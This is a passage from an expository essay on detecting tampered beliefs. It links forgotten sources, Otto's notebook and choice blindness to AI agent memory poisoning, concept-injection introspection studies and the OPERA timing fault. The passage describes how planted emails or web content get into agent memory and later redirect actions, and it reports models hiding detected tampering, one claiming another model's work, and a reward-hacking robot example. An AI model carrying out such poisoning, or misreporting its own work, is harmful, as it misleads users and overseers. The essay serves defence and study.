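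The internalist answer has trouble with *forgotten defeat*. Suppose an operator once heard from an unreliable colleague that the tank is safe up to 195 cm, doubted it, and has since forgotten both the colleague and the doubt. The figure now seems like something the operator has always known. If seeming to remember is a reason to believe, then forgetting the doubt has made the operator's belief better justified, which is odd. An externalist can say that the belief was never justified because its source was unreliable, but the operator has forgotten the source and so can't use that answer.

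The practical result is the same on either theory. An agent that no longer knows why it holds a belief cannot withdraw it when the reasons turn out to be false. If the operator later learns that the colleague invented figures, the operator has no way to connect that to the 195.

### Otto's notebook

Writing things down is one remedy for faulty memory, but a written record may not be very different from a memory. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga recalls that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory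 does for her.

They also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once mistakenly wrote 51st Street in his notebook. On their view, Twin Otto already believes that the museum is on 51st Street. If so, someone who changed Otto's page overnight would change his belief while he slept, and this would not differ in kind from a surgeon altering Inga's memory.

An opponent can say that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, so the forger has falsified a source and Otto acquires the false belief when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers reply that this explanation takes "one step too many", since Otto uses his notebook as automatically as Inga uses her memory. They answer the objection that a notebook is easily lost or damaged by noting that brains are at risk too, and lose some of their abilities during sleep or drunkenness.

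If a person must accept an entry before it counts as a belief, then neither the address forged in Otto's notebook nor one that a surgeon implants in Inga's brain is a belief, because neither person has accepted it. This requirement therefore distinguishes tampering from learning, but it does not distinguish notebooks from brains.

The differences in degree still matter a lot to someone trying to protect Otto. A forger with a pen could change an address in a few minutes alone with his notebook, while nobody can yet rewrite a chosen street number in Inga's brain. But Otto can leave a copy with a friend and compare the two, which Inga can't do with her memory. If the address is false, Otto walks to the wrong street whether he already believed it overnight or only came to believe it when he read it at breakfast.

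### Memory poisoning in AI agents

Many AI agents, meaning programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, now keep something like Otto's notebook. They store text about the user and past work, and read parts of it in later sessions. *Memory poisoning* means getting a false or harmful entry into that store, and it does not require access to the store itself. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, give the example of an email which falsely states that a colleague's address has changed. The falsehood has to pass through three stages, which Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, set out:

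1. *Writing*: the agent reads the email and stores the new address. It may shorten or reword the information, or leave it out.
2. *Retrieval*: later, the user asks the agent to write to the colleague. The memory software searches for relevant entries and may or may not select this one.
3. *Use*: the agent sends the message to the false address, unless it ignores the entry or notices a conflict with other information.

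A false memory entry is usually false when the agent stores it, not altered afterwards. Often the agent has also dropped the source while summarizing, so "a web page claims that the user prefers this brand" becomes "the user prefers this brand". Similarly, a witness who hears about a yield sign may later remember seeing it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the problem to how a language model receives its input. The user's words, web pages and old memories arrive as one continuous text, and the model cannot reliably tell which part came from where.

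Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 cases to measure the problem. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. In each case, an agent worked on an ordinary task using material with planted content. The researchers then checked the agent's memory and gave it a related request in a new session. On average, the planted content got into memory in 50.46% of cases, and 41.05% of the entries written went on to influence the agent's behaviour.

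These averages hide a large difference between the agents. Multiplying the writing rate by the influence rate for each type of attack, then averaging the results, gives a success rate for the whole chain of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. HERMES writes to memory more readily and loads its memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it decides to search. The study covered only one model and two agents, so we can't tell from it how far this pattern holds elsewhere.

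*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models using 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. When the false memory concerned a user's preferences or how the assistant should converse, GPT-5.5 stored it in 99.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. When it was meant to change the assistant's actions, such as how it handles files, the rates ranged from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.0% for GPT-5.4. The rates also depended on the surrounding software, since GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when given the document and memory formats of other companies' assistants.

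### From writing to harm

A writing rate of 99.8% sounds like near-certain harm, but writing is only the beginning of the chain:

P(harm) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)

Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had a retrieval rate of 92% and a usage rate of 54% for false preferences when the later request was related to them. The whole chain therefore succeeded about 50% of the time (0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54). For unrelated requests, retrieval fell to 6% and usage to zero. Across all six models, the chain's success rate on related requests was 41% to 74% for preferences and conversation, and 3% to 66% for actions. On unrelated requests, the success rate never exceeded 5%.

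A false memory can affect a small share of a user's requests and still be likely to harm that user at least once. Suppose that one in twenty of the user's later requests is related to the memory, and that the memory affects half of those. Only 2.5% of all requests then go wrong. But 100 requests would include about five related ones, and if each independently has a 50% chance of going wrong, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

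In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems by planting content once and then letting the agent continue with a long series of ordinary tasks. In the most realistic version, where the memory already held around 50 earlier conversations, the planted content got into memory in 48% to 100% of runs, but the agent acted on it in at most 5.3% of later tasks. With Letta, the content was stored in 96% of runs and had no effect on any later task. With Memora, which had the 5.3% rate, the agent did what the attacker wanted on at least one task in 45% of runs.

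The full memory seems to have helped because the planted entry had to compete with more entries. In runs that began with an empty memory and stayed within one kind of work, attacks tuned to Letta affected 46% of later tasks.

These figures also don't estimate how often real users are harmed. In every test the agent was certain to encounter the planted content, and nobody has measured how often that happens in ordinary use. The attacks counted as successes also vary in severity, from making an assistant recommend the wrong soft drink to making it send confidential files to a stranger.

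### Provenance and retained originals

The witness, the operator with the figure of 195 and the poisoned agent have all lost track of where something came from. The obvious remedy is to store each reading or record with its *provenance*, a trace of where it came from and what has happened to it since. For a log entry, this might include the gauge, the operator, the time and any later corrections. If an engineer finds that one gauge was faulty from March to May, the operator can pick out the entries that depend on its readings from those months.

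Provenance also prevents an agent from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose three entries report that someone cleared the drain on Friday. Before reading them, the operator thinks this is 20% likely, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that each report is four times as likely if the drain was cleared as if it wasn't. Three independent reports raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If two are copies of the third, the odds should rise only to 1 to 1, or 50%. AI agents can produce such copies themselves. Yang and colleagues found that an agent that acts on a planted entry may store an account of what it did and later retrieve both entries. They suggest that the repetition can make the false instruction look like established practice.

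Dash and colleagues recommend that memory software record where each entry came from, and either give less weight to entries from untrusted sources or quarantine them. They did not test this. The software should record the source when the material arrives, because the model may already have mixed up its sources by the time it writes the entry.

A label helps only if the agent heeds it. Pulipaka and colleagues marked outside material as untrusted and told the models not to form memories from it. With both measures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none of the false preferences, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still stored 68% of them.

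Searching for suspicious wording works poorly on plausible falsehoods. The best filter that Dash and colleagues tested, which they had not adapted to memory poisoning, caught 84% of attacks with recognisable warning signs but only 42.5% of those without. A false statement about a Wi-Fi login page, for example, can be worded exactly like a true one. Torres and colleagues screened entries both when the agent saved them and when it retrieved them. In their tests without this screening, about 98% of planted entries got into memory and about 60% later took effect. They report that screening sharply reduced the attack's success while the agents remained useful.

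Keeping the original next to each summary deals with a different problem, the gradual loss of words like "may". The agent can work from the summary most of the time and consult the original before an important decision. A witness can similarly write down what they saw before discussing it with anyone.

### Hash chains

Provenance and originals are of little use if someone can quietly rewrite them. An *append-only log* accepts new entries at the end but allows no changes to old ones. An operator who finds a mistake in entry 2 adds a correction as entry 4, so a reader can see both. (The software then has to show the two together, or an agent that retrieves only entry 2 will act on the mistake.)

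A *hash chain* lets a reader check that nobody has broken the rule. It uses a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and almost any change to the text gives a different one. Each entry's code depends on that entry and the code before it. In a toy version that starts from a code of 0, each new code is the remainder when 37 times the previous code plus 101 times the water level is divided by 997. The last two columns show what happens if someone changes the second level from 188 to 158.

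| Entry | Original level | Original code | Level after the change | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184 | 638 | 184 | 638 |
| 2 | 188 | 720 | 158 | 681 |
| 3 | 191 | 69 | 191 | 620 |

If the forger changes only the level, the code next to it is still 720, but anyone who recalculates it gets 681. If the forger also replaces 720 with 681, the third code should now be 620, but the log still has 69. The forger can replace that one too, and the whole log is then consistent again. A copy of the final code that the forger cannot reach still exposes the change. A supervisor who wrote down 69 on the night of the third entry will see that the log now ends in 620.

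The toy rule is too simple for real use because a forger who changes the second level to 158 can restore the final code to 69 by changing the third level to 304. That reading would look suspicious for a tank 200 cm deep, but a longer log would offer more plausible combinations. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes and is designed to make it infeasible to find two texts with the same code.

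Such a chain exposes decay as well as deliberate changes, since a flipped digit alters the code whatever the cause. It protects only the entries that existed when the supervisor last copied the final code, so someone could still rewrite or delete newer ones. It also can't reveal a reading the operator never logged.

Above all, the codes depend on what the operator wrote, not on the actual water level. If the float sticks at 150 and the operator logs 150, the function still produces a valid code. Likewise, if an AI agent reads a false email and adds the contents to its memory in the normal way, the false entry gets a valid code. The chain can later prove that the entry has not changed since, which helps an investigator but doesn't help an agent decide whether to believe it.

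## Can an agent notice that its internal state has been altered?

A supervisor can expose a forged log because the forger cannot reach the supervisor's copy of the final code. An agent that inspects its own memory or reasoning has no such copy, and it must use the same brain or program that someone may have altered. The alteration can therefore also affect what the agent finds.

### When self-inspection works

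Suppose a surgeon changes the operator's memory of the tank's rim from 200 cm to 220 cm. The new figure feels as familiar as any other. But the operator also remembers that the warning mark is at 196 cm, 4 cm below the rim, which puts the rim at 200 cm. By comparing the two memories, the operator can tell that at least one is wrong, but not which.

A more careful surgeon would also change the second memory, so that the operator remembers the mark as 24 cm below the rim. Comparing the memories would then not reveal the change, because they agree with each other. The flow meters' sum check accepts (15, 20, 35) for the same reason. The surgeon could also leave the contradiction in place and damage the operator's ability to notice contradictions.

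Self-inspection fails if the alteration also affects what the agent compares the altered state with, or the process that does the comparing. Otherwise the check can work, but nobody else benefits unless the agent reports what it found. Experiments on people and language models suggest that agents often don't report such changes.

### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people notice when they get the opposite of what they chose. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table and sometimes asked participants to explain their choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to give participants the photograph they had rejected. To notice the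 swap, participants had to compare a present fact with a remembered intention, a comparison that self-inspection also requires, although the trick did not alter their brains.

Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. They noticed it in at most 26% of trials when everything they said later is counted too. They were no better at noticing swaps between dissimilar faces than between similar ones.

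Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some explanations mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde woman, so participants must have made these up after the swap. Others fitted only the original face, so some trace of the real choice had survived. Johansson and colleagues named the effect *choice blindness*. According to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, researchers have since found it in consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms.

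People may also rely on the wrong cue when they check whether an outcome matches their choice. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), 80 participants moved a cursor to the face they preferred while card backs hid both faces. When the researchers swapped the faces, participants accepted the wrong one 77% of the time. In another condition, the program pushed the cursor to the wrong side but then showed the face the participant had wanted. Participants rejected that face 59% of the time, with high confidence. They seem to have relied on how the movement felt, not on which face they had liked. When they later chose between the same faces, they were less likely to pick their original favourite, so a false belief about their earlier choice had changed their preference.

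The main criticism of this research is that many participants notice the swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 participants and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants remarked on 56% of the swaps of colour photographs and 60% of the swaps of faces. The researchers then told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs. They identified 83% of the unreported photograph swaps, but only 29% of the unreported face swaps. Their pupils had also widened on unreported swaps. Many said they had kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

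Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they did not report. Most of the evidence for that figure comes from the colour photographs. The memory test supports a much lower figure for faces, which Johansson and colleagues used, although unfamiliar faces are also easier to forget. Wider pupils are evidence that something in the participant registered the mismatch, but not that the participant was aware of it.

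Vogel and colleagues had already answered a related objection, that participants accept the swap to please the experimenter. They cite studies that found no link between choice blindness and a wish to make a good impression, and they doubt that pretending to accept the swap would change people's later preferences. But *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Distrust may have made them more willing to speak up, or more careful in checking. Either way, the original 13% measures how often participants reported a swap, and they probably noticed more often than that.

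### Concept injection

With a language model, researchers can alter the internal state itself and know exactly what they changed. As the model processes text, each of its layers represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A concept such as bread corresponds roughly to a direction, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases in those numbers. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, altered Anthropic's Claude models as follows:

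1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record the activations at one layer just before it answers.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The difference is the vector for bread.
3. Give the model an unrelated prompt, multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at that layer.

For example, if activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and "bread" gave (3, 1) while the average word gave (1, 2), the vector would be the difference, (2, −1). Adding it at strength 2 would change activations of (5, 5) to (9, 3).

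Researchers tell the model that they may inject a thought, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about. A second model scores the answer. The answer counts as a success only if it is coherent and the tested model says it detects a thought, names the right concept, and reports the detection before mentioning the concept. The last condition rules out answers in which the model infers the injection from what it has already written.

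At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Weak injections usually had no visible effect, and strong ones made the model incoherent or fixated on the concept. In one failure with the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey left out the prompt's explanation and asked only whether anything unusual was happening, just two of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

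With rates like these, a yes is much more informative than a no. Suppose one session in ten involves an injection, and the model detects 20% of injections with no false alarms. A yes then raises the probability of an injection from 10% to 100%, while a no lowers it only to about 8%.

Lindsey forced a model to answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also added the vector for "bread" to the activations for the text before the forced word, the model more often said it had intended the word, and in his examples it invented a reason. Adding the vector after the forced word had no such effect. The model apparently compares its words with a trace of what it was about to write, so someone who also alters that trace can make the model accept a forced word as its own.

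### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model can also register an injection and deny it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They added the vector only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, so the model could rely only on what it had stored from that exchange.

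When the researchers asked plainly, the probability of a yes was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When they added a document that explained how a model might detect an injection and summarized Lindsey's results, the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. They also translated the activations at intermediate layers into the words they would produce. After an injection, the probability of a yes came close to 100% around layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers.

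The same document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38% in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, so it did not simply teach models to detect changes in their internal states. The 32-billion-parameter model did best, at 84%, when given a vaguely worded question and a page of meaningless filler text. The wording of the question can affect the detection rate as much as the alteration does, so no single rate describes a model.

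*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how the answer arises in Google's Gemma3-27B. Soon after the layer with the injection, some parts of the network respond to the disturbance and suppress later parts that would otherwise produce a "no". The default "no" comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, the answer was "yes" about 40% of the time, with or without an injection.

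The training that teaches a model to refuse some requests may also teach it to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, but false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. At those rates, if only one session in 100 involved an injection, about 92% of the alarms would be false. This trade-off may be avoidable, because a small trained adjustment raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without adding false alarms.

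### Does the model know what was injected?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models detect that something is odd without knowing what it is. They injected 821 concepts into two large open models by adding a vector for each concept to the model's internal activations. Depending on the layer where the concept was injected, one of the models, Qwen3-235B, claimed to detect an injection in up to 54% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in no more than 14%. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should have resembled that concept, but they did not. Even the correct guesses don't require introspection, because adding the vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread" anyway.

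Some of the yes answers counted as detections may also not reflect detection. At many layers, an injected model was as likely to say yes when asked about an injection into a different model as when asked about itself. At one of the better settings, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still said yes more often when asked about an injection into itself than to any of these other questions, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of the detection is real.

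*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* provides further evidence that injections do more than push the model towards "yes". For 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected an injection both when the difference between the two vectors was added and when it was subtracted. If injections worked only by moving the activations along a single "yes" direction, at most one of these could lead to detection. The paper also finds that naming the concept depends on later layers, largely separate from those used for detection, which supports Lederman and Mahowald.

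The results of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues are harder to reconcile with that view. For several injected concepts, their model picked the right one from a list of nine far more often than chance, even though the vector was no longer present when it answered. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may have made the right item more likely without the model recognising it as injected. On present evidence, models can detect such changes, but only crudely. Like a large residual, a detection is a reason to investigate but doesn't show what went wrong.

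### Altered words

Someone can also alter the earlier text that a language model continues from. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, most of which had one assistant reply replaced with text from another source. The researchers asked each model how likely it was that a given reply had been replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and would rate a replaced reply as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. Three older GPT models did worse than guessing.

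When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of any model's continuations mentioned tampering. In one conversation, about a Holocaust denier, the inserted reply discussed unrelated software. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100% when asked, but when it wasn't asked, it continued the conversation as if the reply were not there.

This silence is partly reasonable, since the user had asked for help, not for a check of the conversation. The conversations also came from existing collections, so the models were judging whether a reply fitted the conversation, not recognising their own words. When Wang and colleagues asked models whether they had written earlier work, the answers often depended on superficial clues. Gemini 2.5 Pro said "I remember the whole thinking process" when it claimed another model's successful bug fix as its own.

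Models can also resist an alteration without identifying it. Wang and colleagues inserted earlier answers that contradicted a model's usual preferences, such as an answer favoring blockbuster games when the model normally chose independent ones. In 28% of these trials, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference but still accepted the inserted answer as its own when asked.

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested 19 models by altering their text as they wrote it. While each model answered simple factual questions, software replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf". Cetoli measured *surprisal*, which is −ln *p* for a piece of text to which the model gave probability *p*. Average surprisal over the eight pieces after each replacement rose in all 19 models, by between 0.06 and 0.54. A rise of 0.54 means that the typical probability fell to about 58% of its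 normal value.

Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies commented on the out-of-place word, but fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that it had been substituted. The models attributed it to a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the question. One answered that a week has seven days, followed this with "Rowboat", then apologised and said it had meant to write "That's all!"

The result is weaker evidence that the models failed to introspect than it seems. An odd word makes any text harder to predict, whoever wrote it, so the rise in surprisal does not show that the models detected interference with their own output. Nothing in the prompt suggested that interference was possible, so a typo was a sensible guess. The software also replaced "the" in the models' explanations, so a model that worked out which word was missing could not have written that word.

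### A reference outside the agent

An agent can register an alteration without reporting it, so its silence is poor evidence that nothing has changed. Asking directly helps, as it did with Claude Sonnet 4. Outside measurements can sometimes detect changes that the agent doesn't report. Reading the intermediate layers of the 32-billion-parameter model revealed injections even when the model answered that there were none. In the photograph experiment, pupil size alone distinguished swapped from unswapped trials about 65% of the time, better than chance but not reliable for any single trial.

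These instruments still depend on the alteration leaving a trace in the agent. Checking against a copy kept elsewhere avoids this limitation. The company that runs an AI system can compare the conversation the model received with its own log of what the model wrote, which would expose an inserted reply however well it imitated the model's style. An injection into the activations leaves both the text and the stored model unchanged, so to detect one, the company could run an untouched copy of the model on the same text and compare the two sets of activations.

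All the experiments relied on such a reference. Johansson and colleagues knew which photographs they had swapped, and Lindsey knew which vector he had added. Without that knowledge, a participant's fluent explanation or a model's account of why it had said "bread" would have looked like a true report.

As with the flow meters, the reference must be out of reach of whoever altered the agent. The agent must also be willing to trust it. An operator who remembers a rim at 220 cm and measures 200 with a steel tape will be tempted to blame the tape, because the false memory feels like knowledge. It helps if the operator decided, before any alteration, that a second measurement with a different tape would settle the question.

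## How can an agent tell which kind of failure it faces?

If a tape measure contradicts the operator's memory of the rim, the error could be in the memory, the tape or the operator's reading of the tape. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general difficulty in 1906. Every prediction depends on more than one assumption, so a failed prediction does not show which assumption is false. Philosophers call this *Duhem's problem*.

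A predicted gauge reading depends on at least three assumptions: the flow model is right, the gauge measures the level correctly, and nothing alters the reading before it reaches the operator. If these together imply a reading of 230 cm and the operator sees 250 cm, at least one of them is false. The mismatch alone doesn't show which, so the operator can keep any one of them by rejecting another.

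Some explanations are still better than others. Before the prediction failed, the operator already had reasons to trust some of the assumptions more than others, and the explanations also imply different results for further measurements.

### What the residuals reveal

The operator can learn little from one residual but more from how a series of them changes over time. The next table is for an operator who measured the level directly at the start and has predicted it from the recorded flows ever since.

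| Cause | Typical residuals | What else could produce them |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Scatter around zero with no trend | A falsification that fits the model |
| Offset | Jump to a new average and stay there | One unrecorded delivery of water |
| Drift | Move slowly away from zero | A small, steady leak into the tank |
| Model failure | Depend on conditions, such as rain | A gauge that rain affects |
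| Manipulation | Whatever the manipulator chooses | Any of the above |

Every pattern has at least two possible causes. A drifting gauge and a steady leak can produce identical residuals for months, so no statistical analysis of those residuals can tell them apart. Tampering has no distinctive pattern, and false data may leave no residual at all, as with the three flow meters.

The patterns also depend on how the operator makes the predictions. A Kalman filter corrects its estimate after each reading, so the estimate gradually drifts toward a false level if the gauge is wrong. With the gain of 0.22 from the earlier example, a sudden 20 cm offset produces a residual of 20 cm at first, but less than 2 cm ten readings later. An operator who looks only at recent residuals would think the problem had gone away. Keeping a second prediction that ignores the gauge helps avoid this mistake.

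### Diagnosing a 20 cm gap

Suppose the operator also looks after a deeper tank, whose rim is at 300 cm. Its gauge has a small display on the casing and sends its readings by cable to a control room. One morning the control room shows 250 cm, but the model predicts 230 cm. The operator considers three explanations. The gauge may have developed an offset, water may have entered by a route the model leaves out, or something may have altered the reading between the gauge and the control room. Based on past experience, the operator gives these explanations odds of 60:35:5.

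The operator lowers a dipstick into the water, and it reads 230. Then the operator looks at the gauge's display, which also reads 230.

| Explanation | Before any check | After the dipstick | After the local display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset in the gauge | 60% | 92% | 21% |
| Unmodelled inflow | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered transmission | 5% | 8% | 79% |

The dipstick rules out the inflow, because extra water would have raised the actual level to 250. It doesn't separate the other two explanations, since both imply that the water is at 230. Their odds stay at 60 to 5, so the probability of altered transmission is 5/65, or about 8%.

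The local display does distinguish an offset in the gauge from an altered reading. If something altered the reading on the cable, the display should still show 230. The operator gives 230 a probability of 0.9 under alteration, because the alteration might have happened inside the casing. If the gauge has an offset, the display should show 250, and the operator gives 230 a probability of only 0.02, perhaps from misreading the display. The display shows 230, so the odds of offset against alteration become 60 × 0.02 to 5 × 0.9, or 1.2 to 4.5, and the probability of alteration rises to about 79%. If the display had shown 250, that probability would have fallen below 1%.

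A second screen in the control room would not have helped, because it takes its figure from the same cable and would show 250 under all three explanations. The agent needs to check the same fact in a way that the suspected cause would not affect. The dipstick relies on neither the gauge nor the cable. The display relies on the gauge's float but not the cable, so if the display and the control room show different figures, the fault must lie between them.

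The 79% depends on the starting odds. If alteration had started at 1% instead of 5%, with the other four percentage points added to the offset, the same two checks would leave alteration at about 41%. The calculation also assumes that the dipstick is right, that the list of explanations is complete and that only one thing has gone wrong. Even if the reading was altered, the cause could be accidental, since a faulty converter on the cable could also add 20 cm. The operator could next disconnect the gauge and send a known signal through the cable. This would reveal a faulty converter, but it might not reveal a person who recognised the test and left the signal unchanged.

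### The OPERA neutrino anomaly

In September 2011 physicists reported that neutrinos, nearly massless particles that pass easily through rock, had apparently travelled faster than light. The neutrinos came from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and the OPERA detector recorded them about 730 km away, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Light takes about 2.4 milliseconds to cover that distance. The version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* that Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011) submitted to a journal that November reports that 15,223 neutrinos arrived on average 57.8 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, enough time for light to travel about 17 metres.

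The gap was 6.2 standard deviations from zero, which was enough to rule out chance but not a fault that affected every neutrino's measurement in the same way. Adam and colleagues offered no physical interpretation and asked other physicists to look for mistakes.

There was already strong evidence against the result. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion, whereas OPERA measured its neutrinos as faster than light by 24 parts in a million. Duhem's problem arises again here, because the supernova's neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, and both measurements could be right if a neutrino's speed depends on its energy. The OPERA data showed no clear difference in speed between neutrinos of higher and lower energy, though the errors were too large to rule one out.

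The first major check used a different beam. CERN's original pulses lasted 10.5 microseconds, and nobody could tell when within a pulse a particular neutrino had started, so the analysis had to compare the two time distributions statistically. CERN then sent pulses only three nanoseconds long, and twenty neutrinos from these arrived 62.1 nanoseconds early on average. This ruled out a mistake in the statistics. According to CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, it also confirmed the accuracy of OPERA's timing. That claim was too strong, because both tests used the same underground clock and an error in it would have affected both results.

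The fault was in that clock's connection to the surface. A time signal from a GPS receiver travelled down 8.3 km of optical fibre, and the clock's reading had to allow for the delay. The team had measured the delay in 2006 and 2007, and measured it again in December 2011 using a second fibre. If the signal takes *A* nanoseconds by the normal route and *B* by the other, sending it down both at once gives the difference, *A* − *B*. Sending it down one and back up the other gives the sum, *A* + *B*. Adding the two results and halving the total gives *A*.

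The delay was 73 nanoseconds longer than before because the cable was not properly connected. Too little light reached the receiver, so its circuit responded late. The clock therefore ran behind by the same amount and recorded every neutrino as arriving too early. The signal's scatter had also risen from 3.2 to 6.0 nanoseconds. Once the team reconnected the cable, the delay and the scatter returned to their old values.

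The second fault was that the clock's oscillator ran slightly fast. When the team fed in test signals exactly one millisecond apart, the detector recorded a gap that was 0.124 nanoseconds too long. The error grew for 0.6 seconds, reaching up to 74 nanoseconds, and then disappeared when the clock synchronised again. It made neutrinos seem to arrive late, which hid part of the first error. If the two errors had cancelled exactly, the neutrinos would have appeared to travel at the speed of light, and the team would have had little reason to inspect the cable.

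To find out how long the fibre had been faulty, which measuring it in 2011 couldn't show, the physicists used muons, particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. A few travel almost horizontally through a thin part of the mountain and cross OPERA, then another detector, LVD, about 160 metres further on. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues, 2012) reports 306 of them in data from 2007 to 2012. The interval between the two detectors' recorded times averaged 668 nanoseconds from August 2008 to December 2011, but 595 before and after that period. The difference of 73 ± 9 nanoseconds matched the fibre fault. The muons also revealed the fast oscillator.

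This check didn't need the neutrino beam or the distance to CERN, but by itself it couldn't show which detector's clock had shifted. Agafonova and colleagues point out that LVD's three clocks agreed with one another, but all three took their time from one master clock, so a shift in the master would have moved them together. The size and end date of the shift show that it was OPERA's clock, because they fit the repair there. The evidence for the return to normal in 2012 is thin, since it comes from nine muons.

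A different detector, ICARUS, timed the neutrinos themselves. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reports that the seven it recorded from the short pulses arrived within 0.3 nanoseconds of the time expected for light, with a statistical error of 4.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 9.0. ICARUS shared the beam, the GPS link to CERN and much of the distance survey with OPERA, but its underground timing was separate, and its team calibrated it a few weeks after the run. A large error in anything the two detectors shared should have affected both. Like the display on the gauge, ICARUS helped locate the fault because it was only partly independent.

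With both faults corrected, OPERA's neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, which was within the statistical error of 7.4 nanoseconds. CERN announced in June 2012 that four experiments at Gran Sasso had found speeds consistent with that of light. Both faults were instrument failures. The fibre calibrations of 2006 and 2007 had been correct, but they no longer applied after the connection changed in 2008, and nobody noticed at the time.

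### Two worlds with the same observations

The OPERA team could measure the suspect fibre in another way. An agent that has no other way to measure may be unable to identify the failure, however much data it collects. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved this for an agent that learns what is good from a reward signal. Each state of the world has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only an observed reward, which a *corruption function* may have changed. The corruption could be a sensor fault, a programming mistake or tampering. The agent's *regret* is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the truth from the start.

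In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. Suppose it has 100 time steps to divide between the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, and the kitchen, where it observes 0. In one possible world both observations are correct, and in another both are reversed, so the true reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower.

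The robot sees the same thing in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends 80 steps in the shower, its regret is 20 in the first world and 80 in the second. If it spends 50 steps in each place, its regret is 50 in both. The two regrets always add up to 100, so the larger is at least 50, half the worst possible regret.

The proof applies the same trick to any world. It replaces every true reward *r* with 1 − *r*, and changes the corruption function so that the observations stay the same. Suppose the agent collects a total true reward of *G* over *t* steps in the original world, where the best possible total is *M* and the worst is *m*. In the mirror world it collects *t* − *G*, and the best possible total is *t* − *m*. Its two regrets therefore add up to

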